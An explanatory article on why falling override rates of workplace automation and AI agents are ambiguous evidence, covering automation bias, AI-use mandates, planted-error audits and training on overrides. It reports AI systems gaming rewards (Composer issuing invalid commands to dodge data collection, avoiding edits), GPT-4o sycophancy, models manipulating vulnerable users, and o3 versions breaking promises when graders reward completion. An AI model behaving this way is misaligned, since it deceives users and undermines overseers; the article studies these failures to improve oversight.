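At nine of the Dutch firms that used cobots, operators monitored the robot less over time. People who aren't watching a robot can't correct it, so a drop in overrides at those firms could have meant either that the robot was working better or that nobody noticed its mistakes.

Let $e$ be the share of a system's outputs that are faulty, $c$ the share of faulty outputs that operators catch, and $w$ the share of sound outputs that they override by mistake. Then

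$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,w$$

Suppose operators override 2% of a system's outputs and never override a sound one. The system might be wrong 2.5% of the time, with operators catching 80% of its errors, so 5 faulty outputs in every 1,000 get through. Or it might be wrong 20% of the time, with operators catching only 10% of its errors, so 180 get through. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish them. It also doesn't count cases where operators have disabled a system without overriding it, for example by clamping its limits.

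### Attention moves away from a system that usually works

*Complacency* is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. *Automation bias* is accepting an automated output without adequate checking. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained both tendencies in terms of attention.

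An operator with several jobs has to divide his attention between them. If the automation rarely fails, he usually finds nothing wrong when he checks it, while his other jobs often need him to do something. He therefore checks the automation less and may miss the occasional failure. This is why complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

One of the main experiments in the review, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, used a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them, so the failures were easy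 enough to see.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) separated two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to act because an automated aid is silent, and a *commission error* is following its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an aid that announced when they needed to act. When the aid wrongly stayed silent, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time. An investigator can find commission errors by reviewing accepted advice. Omission errors are harder to find because the aid produced nothing to accept or reject.

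Skill gives little protection against complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not eliminate complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

People make the same kind of mistake with AI chatbots. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group averaged about 73%, and the group that saw the unaltered advice averaged 85%. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show how well the physicians would have done alone. The trial used GPT-4o, an older model. Newer models make fewer errors, but physicians may also check them less.

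A more accurate system can let more errors through if its operators check it less carefully. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of outputs are undetected errors. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 4%, but the operators relax and catch only 40% of the errors. Now 2.4% of outputs are undetected errors, although the override rate has fallen from 8% to 1.6%.

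### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people inspect less carefully when a robot has inspected first. At the Technical University of Berlin, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered.

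Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The inspection was staged, but nobody expressed doubt about it. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter they missed 5 of 24 defects.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those 5 defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. In an earlier experiment they cite, people using a diagnostic aid also looked up the information that would have exposed an error but still missed the error.

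The evidence for the difference is moderate. The published p-value is 0.029, but the test statistic (Z = −1.83) would give about 0.07 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but the study is small and needs repeating. Its participants were students with no experience of this kind of work.

The robot would still have been worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects and students added 3.3, so together they would have found about 98%, whereas students alone found about 80%. But the second inspection was less useful than a manager would expect from how well people inspect on their own.

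How hard a second inspector works seems to depend on how good the first one is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a paper on pairs of human inspectors, cites earlier research in which people did not reduce their effort when they followed a moderately reliable partner and sometimes worked harder when they followed a poor one.

### Employers that require staff to use AI

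Workers may also accept a system's output because their employer rewards them for using it. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some employers require staff to use a set number of *tokens* (the units of text an AI model processes) or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the article at length. In the article, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, points out that people can consume many tokens without creating much value. Research he co-authored found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

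The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026).

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees of a Chinese medical-device company sent to its internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% of them tried it in its first month. The company then required 200 queries a month and fined employees 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they repeatedly fell short. Three months later, 59% had used the assistant at least once.

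Many employees were using the assistant to fill a quota. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7–8%. About 31% of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July 2025, headquarters halved the target to 100. Some branches treated the memo as a guideline and kept the old target for months, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets at the same time. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. The number of original, work-related queries hardly changed. Sales staff sold 7% more, although that figure comes from only eight branches. The branches were not assigned at random, but those that switched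 and those that didn't had been similar beforehand.

Filler queries would lower the override rate, because employees have no reason to reject answers they don't need. Suppose they reject 10% of the answers they need and none of the others. With filler at 31% of queries, the logged override rate would be 6.9%. When filler fell to 18% under the lower target, the logged rate would have risen to 8.2%. A manager might conclude that the assistant had got worse, when employees were only making fewer unnecessary queries.

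Workers sometimes leave errors in place deliberately. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, mentions an employee who does not correct the AI's mistakes for fear of being fired once it has learned the job. An override log would record these outputs as accepted, although the worker knows they are wrong. The same article describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and workers elsewhere who have to present plans they wrote themselves as AI-made to get them approved. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

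Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School use the term *symbolic adoption* for endorsing a technology but carrying on as before. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises their working paper on managers who have to approve systems that would reduce their own authority. A manager whose work shifts from deciding to monitoring has a reason to say yes and change nothing, even if the system would help the company. Narayandas applied the idea to employees generally in an interview for *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026). He recalled salespeople who refused to enter data into early sales software because it might expose how they really won deals. The theory gives a plausible motive for faking adoption but no estimate of how many people do it.

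Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, reports a widely covered survey in which three in ten of 2,400 office workers in five countries were "actively sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. This figure is not an override rate, because the survey's definition of sabotage includes refusing to use a tool, ignoring guidelines, deliberately producing poor work and entering company data into unapproved platforms. The definition would cover both someone who refuses a tool because it gives wrong answers and someone who likes AI but prefers a different product. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, sells AI software to businesses, so it has an interest in presenting low use as a problem with the staff.

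Compulsory use doesn't always lead to faking. CUHK Business School describes an experiment at a large online education company in China, where an AI tool suggested teachers for prospective customers' trial classes. The researchers made sales staff use it temporarily to allow a fair evaluation, and were surprised that the staff kept using it afterwards. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* argues that compulsion can help people discover what a tool is good for. The outcomes may have differed because the sales staff had to use the tool for a specific decision, while the medical-device employees could meet their target with any query.

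### When overriding costs more than accepting

An operator may suspect an error and still let it through because an override would cost him too much. Let $p$ be the probability, in his view, that the output is wrong, $L$ what he would lose by accepting a wrong output, and $k$ the cost to him of overriding. If he considers only his own costs, he overrides when

$$p > \frac{k}{L}$$

Suppose a worker must spend ten minutes on forms to override an output, and thirty minutes on rework if he accepts one that is wrong. If he considers only his own time, he overrides only when he thinks the output has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. He accepts outputs that he thinks have a 25% chance of being wrong, however serious the error would be for somebody else.

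If managers punish an operator for a bad outcome after he overrides the system but excuse one after he follows it, $k$ rises and $L$ falls, and he may never override.

Reviewers also override less when they are short of time. Suppose a reviewer has to handle 300 outputs in a 7.5-hour shift, and a proper check takes five minutes. He can check only 90 of them. Unless he can spot suspicious outputs at a glance, he will catch at most about 30% of the errors, even if he is conscientious.

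Strom and colleagues made overriding harder in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two American hospitals, published in 2010. For one group, the ordering system almost completely blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take both. These clinicians gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with about 14% under the hospitals' usual practice, which relied on pharmacists to query such orders.

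The block greatly increased compliance, but it also prevented some correct orders. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Part of the increase in compliance may have come from the warning itself, because the block differed from usual practice in more than how hard it was to override.

### Checks that work when overrides are rare

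The most direct check is to plant known errors among the system's outputs and count how many the operators catch. Airport security software does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and recording whether the screener reports them.

Suppose two teams use the same system, which is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 outputs. Both teams accept 95% of outputs. An investigator plants ten errors in each team's work, and Team A catches eight while Team B catches one. If each team catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, their results per 1,000 ordinary outputs are as follows.

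| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Sound outputs overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Total overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty outputs accepted | 10 | 45 |

Team B overrides as often as Team A, but nearly always in the wrong place, and it lets through more than four times as many errors.

Ten planted errors are enough to show that the teams differ, since chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But they give only a rough estimate of each team's catch rate. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97% for Team A and from under 1% to 45% for Team B. If Team A had caught 40 of 50, its interval would narrow to about 66% to 90%.

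Planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. If they are too obvious, both teams will look vigilant, and if they are too subtle, even a careful team will fail. Testers can control for difficulty as the Berlin experiment did, by giving the same cases to people who work without the system's output. The students in that experiment missed 15% of the defects when they worked alone, so only misses beyond that rate could be due to the robot. Planting too many errors can make operators more watchful than usual. Someone must also be able to withdraw every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

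The investigator can then ask operators about the errors they let through. An operator who noticed an error but didn't want to fill in the form needs an easier way to override, while one who never noticed it may need fewer competing tasks or more time.

Where planting errors would be unsafe, independent experts can review a random sample of accepted outputs without knowing who accepted them. In the example, 200 accepted outputs would contain about two errors from Team A and nine or ten from Team B. If the experts also review a sample of overrides, the investigator can compare how often each team accepts sound and faulty outputs. Team A accepts 99% of sound outputs and 20% of faulty ones, while Team B accepts 95% and 90%, so Team B's decisions depend little on whether the output is right. The same comparison would work for people who approve an AI agent's actions.

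The time operators spend before accepting an output is easier to collect but supports fewer conclusions. Someone who approves a twenty-page report after four seconds has not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful checking, because the students who inspected boards after the robot took as long as those who worked alone and still missed more defects. If managers set a minimum reading time, staff could leave the document open without reading it, much as the medical-device employees repeated their queries.

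## Correcting a system from the overrides it receives

If most of operators' overrides turn out to be right, engineers can use them to correct the system. Each override shows what the system recommended and what a skilled person did instead. Developers of AI chatbots pay people to produce similar data by comparing pairs of answers.

The developers then apply *preference learning*, in which a program fits a numerical value to each option so that the options people usually prefer get higher values. Once the program can also estimate values for options that nobody has compared, developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high estimated values. An operator's override can serve as one of these comparisons.

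### Learning from doctors who disagree

Singh and colleagues, whose five reasons for overriding a clinical system appeared earlier, propose to train such systems this way. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist, instead of starting the drug the system recommended, has shown that she prefers the referral. They give the probability of that choice as

$$P(a \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a,c) - R(s,r,c)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

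- $r$ is the system's recommendation, $a$ is the alternative, and $a \succ r$ means that the doctor prefers $a$.
- $R$ is the value of an action for a patient in state $s$ at a clinic with context $c$, which includes how the clinic gets paid.
- $\kappa$ is the doctor's skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1.
- $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are positive constants that set how much skill matters.
- $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the two actions have equal value.

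Suppose the referral is worth 1 unit more than the drug, $\beta_0$ is 0.2 and $\beta_1$ is 2. A doctor with a skill of 0.9 prefers the referral 88% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.15 prefers it 62% of the time. The skilled doctor's choice is therefore better evidence of which action is worth more. In training, the program searches for the values of $R$ that make the doctors' choices most probable.

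Doctors can also change a recommendation without rejecting it. Halving a dose indicates that the drug was right and the dose too high, so engineers learn more from it than from a refusal. But if a doctor accepts 95% of recommendations without examining them, which is automation bias, her agreement is almost no evidence that they are good.

Only some overrides should change the system's values. Each of the five types calls for a different correction:

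| Why the doctor overrode | Correction |
|---|---|
| Missing context | Add the missing fact to the system's inputs |
| Judgment | Change the values, so that the system recommends something else in such cases |
| Workflow | Leave the override out of the training data |
| Protocol | Add the clinic's rule to the context |
| Lack of skill | Keep the recommendation and help the doctor carry it out, for instance with a checklist or dosing schedule |

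Singh and colleagues suggest that software could estimate the type by treating a doctor's consistent rejection of one kind of recommendation as a sign of low skill, particularly if most skilled colleagues accept that kind. This rule could misclassify someone who has private information. For example, operators at the Swedish chemical plant had to allow for warm cooling water every summer, so their overrides would also have been consistent and confined to one kind of case.

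### When 35 of 50 doctors reject a sound recommendation

Singh and colleagues give an example in which the fifth type matters most. A system recommends that primary-care doctors start certain heart-failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. The recommendation is sound, but 35 of 50 doctors override it because they have never started a patient on the drug and don't trust themselves to do it.

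A program that counted every doctor equally would measure a 70% preference for the alternative. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, it would estimate that referral is worth $\ln(35/15) \approx 0.85$ units more than the drug, and it would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*.

The mistake would also be hard to discover. Once the system stops recommending the drug, doctors have nothing to override, so the override rate falls and the system appears to have improved. Singh and colleagues advise occasionally showing suppressed recommendations and comparing them with medical guidelines.

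Weighting by skill may prevent the mistake. Suppose the 35 doctors have a skill of 0.2 and the other 15 have a skill of 0.9. If $\beta_0$ is 0.1 and $\beta_1$ is 1, the total weight is 10.5 for the 35 overrides and 15 for the 15 acceptances, so the program does not learn to suppress the drug. If $\beta_0$ is 0.5 instead, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and it still does. Singh and colleagues do not give values for these constants.

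The formula also describes lack of skill poorly. If the drug is worth more than the referral, the formula never gives a doctor more than a 50% chance of preferring the referral, however unskilled she is. It models unskilled doctors as choosing at random, but the 35 doctors all lean the same way. Reducing their weight makes the error smaller without removing its cause, so the result depends heavily on recognising that these overrides reflect a lack of skill.

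The program has to estimate skill too, which it does by checking how well its current values predict each doctor's choices. This is circular, because if the program has wrongly learned to favour referral, the doctors who refer will look skilled. Singh and colleagues would therefore check the finished model against patients' outcomes and start again if the actions it prefers were associated with worse outcomes. That check faces the difficulties described under "Testing whether overrides improve the outcome". Singh and colleagues also warn that the weighting would amplify any bad habit that skilled doctors share.

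The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, the 50 doctors are hypothetical, and the paper reports no validation of weighting by skill.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

Preference learning can also fail because the system cannot represent what people care about. It then picks the best of the explanations available to it, even if all of them are wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies how a robot could detect this problem.

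In one of their examples, a robot arm carries a cup to a table. The only thing it can learn about is how much the person wants the cup kept close to the table, which it represents by a weight $\theta$. When somebody pushes the arm, a standard learning rule updates the weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{push}} - \Phi_{\text{plan}})$$

$\Phi_{\text{plan}}$ is the cup's distance from the table, added up along the planned path, and $\Phi_{\text{push}}$ is the same total for the path after the push. $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. A push that lowers the cup reduces $\Phi_{\text{push}}$, which raises $\theta$, so the robot then keeps the cup closer to the table. This works well if the person wanted the cup lower.

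But suppose the cup is tilted and the person keeps pushing the arm to hold it upright. The robot has no representation of the cup's angle. Each push also changes the cup's height slightly, so the robot adjusts its preferred height. The cup is still tilted on the next attempt, and the height may now be wrong too. In the example, the robot's path began to oscillate.

Bobu and colleagues' solution uses the effort that the person wasted, judged by what the robot can represent. Let $u$ be the actual push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the height by the same amount. The robot's confidence that it can explain the push is

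$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and $\lambda$ reflects how much people avoid effort. Suppose two pushes each have a squared size of 10. One goes almost straight down, and the smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared size of 9, so the difference is 1. The other mostly turns the cup, and a push with a squared size of 1 would have changed the height as much. The difference is now 9, and the robot's confidence is one-ninth as high. With low confidence, it barely changes $\theta$.

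The researchers calibrated the method on pushes from 12 people and then tested it with 12 more. When participants corrected something the robot could not represent, the method kept the robot's paths significantly closer to the intended ones than the standard rule did. When they corrected something it could represent, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. The robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, because it had no representation of the cup's angle and somebody would have to add one first.

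The method can fail to detect that the robot lacks a goal if one of the goals it does have happens to fit the correction. In another test, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a goal the robot could not represent. Some of their paths also passed well clear of a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they were protecting the laptop. The more goals a system can represent, the more likely it is that one will fit by accident. The system may need many varied corrections to rule out all of these accidental fits.

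Low confidence can mean either that the robot cannot represent the person's goal or that the person doesn't act as the robot's model of people predicts, and the method cannot distinguish the two. When people tried to keep a cup near the table, most lowered it gradually, although the robot's measure favoured lowering it to table height at once. The robot therefore had low confidence when given single demonstrations, even though it could represent the goal.

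Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask when it can't explain a correction or, in some settings, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction protects what the robot has already learned, but it would be a bad policy for a workplace system whose operators have information the system lacks. Overrides that such a system can't explain should go to an engineer, who can ask the operators what they were responding to.

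### When a machine should accept being overruled

Engineers also have to decide whether a system should obey an override it can't explain. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a mathematical argument for letting people intervene. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is $U$, but it is uncertain what $U$ is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and let the person decide. If the person allows the plan only when $U$ is positive, then

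$$\text{value of waiting} = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The right-hand side is the better of acting at once and switching off, so waiting is never worse than either.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. The override gives the robot information it lacked, so a robot designed to serve the person has no reason to prevent it.

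The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability $q$, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth $6 - 10q$, so it beats acting at once only if $q$ is below 40%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it estimates a 95% chance of +10, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10q$, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which people err less when more is at stake, and reach the same general conclusion. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error.

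In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a person who gives a robot a series of orders. They prove that a robot that infers what the person wants as well as possible from those orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better whenever the person is fallible. The more mistakes the person makes, the less useful each order is and the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying some orders, though it also learns what the person wants more slowly.

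These proofs assume that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. With no representation of the cup's angle, for example, the cup-carrying robot could mistake the person's pushes for human error, and by the same mathematics it should then ignore these corrections.

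As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey its first few orders (ten in their simulation) while testing its model of the person's preferences. After each order, the robot updates its estimate of those preferences and checks whether it would now choose the same action itself. With the right features, it should nearly always agree, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved the robots that lacked features and did no harm to the others. Giving a robot irrelevant extra features was also safer than leaving out relevant ones. The simulated people's errors followed a simple formula, so the results support obedience as a default more than any particular threshold.

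### The hazard of rewarding fewer overrides

A company might skip all this and train its system with a reward for fewer overrides. In the earlier example, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and operators override 8% of outputs and miss errors in another 2%. Halving the number of errors would cut the override rate to 4% and leave uncaught errors in 1% of outputs. Making errors half as easy to notice would also cut the override rate to 4%, and so earn the same reward, but it would leave uncaught errors in 6% of outputs.

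Cursor, which makes programming software, for example, trains its coding agent Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, its rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Users can't reject edits the agent never makes, so a drop in rejected edits could have looked like progress.

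Composer also learned to exploit a loophole in how Cursor collected its data. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor found both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. This is plausible when a user can see that the code doesn't work, but less so for faults that appear months later.

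Training on approval can also make a system flatter people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, but it had made several changes at once and did not separate their effects.

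Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had no measurement to support their unease, much like an operator who distrusts a controller but can't say why. OpenAI released the model because the small group of users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

An experiment with simulated users suggests that the harm can be harder to see than general flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who sampled 50 users at random would have about a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable one.

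Training can spread unwanted habits even when it doesn't reward them directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of a program's actions, yet a trait that tended to accompany good actions also became more common. If a clinical system's confident wording happened to accompany the recommendations that doctors accept, training might make all of its recommendations sound more confident, including the bad ones.

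A system may also learn to pursue the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

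| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The figures are still good evidence that training on rewards can produce this behaviour, because the copies of each version differed only in the documents they had learned from.

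If operators' overrides supply the reward, a system like the late version might behave well only where it expects operators to check. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Further training may not separate the two either, because penalising the system for each error that operators catch could teach it which errors they catch.

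Where engineers can measure the outcome of the work, they can reduce the hazard by rewarding that outcome instead of the operator's acceptance. They can also keep some experienced reviewers' overrides out of the training data and use them only as a check. If the override rate falls after training among ordinary operators but not among those reviewers, the system has probably become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Planting known errors before and after training would also show whether operators catch fewer of them afterward.

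## Reading disuse and overrides when deploying AI agents

Users of AI agents rarely see all of an agent's work, which makes it harder to detect a system that has learned to please its reviewers. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages for an hour, then return a result with a short summary. A doctor who gets a single drug recommendation can accept, change or refuse it. An agent's user can also interrupt the agent midway, remove some of its permissions, redo the work by hand or give the next job to a different tool.

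Logs record some of these responses more reliably than others. Software usually logs an interruption, but it probably won't log that a user accepted a report and then rewrote it in another program. Narrowing an agent's permissions can also lower the override rate, because users don't have to stop bad emails from an agent that can't send email.

The override rate also depends on what counts as one opportunity to override. If an agent takes 40 steps and its user stops it once, the rate is 2.5% per step or 100% per task. The two rates can differ for good reason, because small errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step spoils the result, the result of a 40-step task will be right only 67% of the time. A user could then correctly approve 99% of the steps and correctly reject a third of the results.

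### What users of coding agents approve, interrupt and reject

Some of the best data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the company described how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

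Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each action and started watching the overall course of the work. Counting only refused permission requests might therefore make it look as if they had stopped supervising. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and people who keep using an agent for months may differ from those who give up early.

Many interruptions were not complaints about the agent's work. Anthropic classified 32% as providing missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue on their own. Only the first group clearly resembles an override, and it mixes cases where the agent lacked information that only the user had with cases where the agent made a mistake.

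Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Like any low override rate, this could mean that most of the requests were harmless or that users had stopped reading them.

Contributions to software projects give a clearer view of rejection, because maintainers decide in public whether to merge each proposed change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 contributions that developers made with Claude Code to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with about 91% of similar contributions written by people. Of the merged contributions, 54.9% had no further revisions. The override rate was therefore 16% counting only rejections, and 54% counting revisions as well. The revisions often involved bug fixes, documentation and the project's own standards.

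Code that passes a project's automated tests may still give its maintainers reason to reject it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. About half of those that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected human-written code that their projects had accepted. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and they dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share is probably out of date.

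### Users who cannot see enough, or cannot refuse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue a goal, judge each request for permission and keep track of a plan that changes quickly. After enough requests, users develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the underlying work, which makes them less able to recognise a bad step.

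The paper cites a study of experienced developers who used two shortcuts when supervising coding agents. They trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The first shortcut fails if an agent departs from its plan or writes a report that conceals a failure, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research documenting such reports. METR's maintainers give a reason to doubt the second shortcut.

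Their position paper presents no new data, and some of its evidence on declining skill comes from essay writing and other uses of chatbots. The argument is stronger on attention, where it builds on decades of research into automation. They suggest adding friction at important decisions, rotating the people who supervise and giving them practice at the work itself. For an investigator, this means a team's override rate may fall over a year because its members have lost the ability to object.

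Other workers have no power to override in the first place. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who had worked with an AI system for at least three months. They sort the systems into three roles:

| Role | Who was interviewed | Who decides | What an absence of overrides could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 doctors, using diagnostic aids | The doctor | Agreement, or inadequate checking |
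| Arbiter | 5 bankers, using automated loan decisions | The system | The bankers had no authority to change the decision |
| Manager | 5 workers, using scheduling, hiring or planning systems | The system, formally or by custom | Departing from its instructions was difficult or unusual |

The last column is an inference from the roles, since the interviews did not measure override rates. The bankers had to explain loan refusals to customers even though the system had made the decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is, but a company can easily create the same situation with an agent by telling staff they are responsible for its work and giving them no time to change it.

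Workers may also make up for an agent's limits without rejecting its output. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of a university project to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund. A single faculty's transactions would exceed 35,000 rows a year, more than the model could process at once, so the insider wrote a program that joined and summarised the data, then gave Copilot the summaries.

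The workaround shows exactly what the fault is, but Copilot's usage log would show only successful questions. The workaround also created a new risk, because if the program summarised a transaction wrongly, Copilot would give a wrong answer, and the university's official IT staff might not know that the program existed. The insider developed it in private, partly because of a dispute with managers over who controlled such projects. The account comes from one side of that dispute, so it is better evidence of the technical limit than of the managers' motives.

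### Did mismatches with workers' needs cause 83% of incidents?

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) make a much larger claim in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They analysed a public database of AI failures and concluded that 83% of workplace incidents stemmed from AI systems that did not behave as workers wanted. The abstract mentions 1,524 incident reports, but the 83% is a share of only 214 incidents.

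The method section starts from 1,256 incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the news coverage and classified 286 of them as having happened at work. It then looked for 171 work tasks, such as gathering legal research, and found at least one in 214 incidents. For each task, 202 workers had rated which of two opposite traits they would want in an AI system, across 12 pairs such as *practical* or *imaginative*. (The analysis kept the 153 workers who had rated at least one of the tasks that appeared.)

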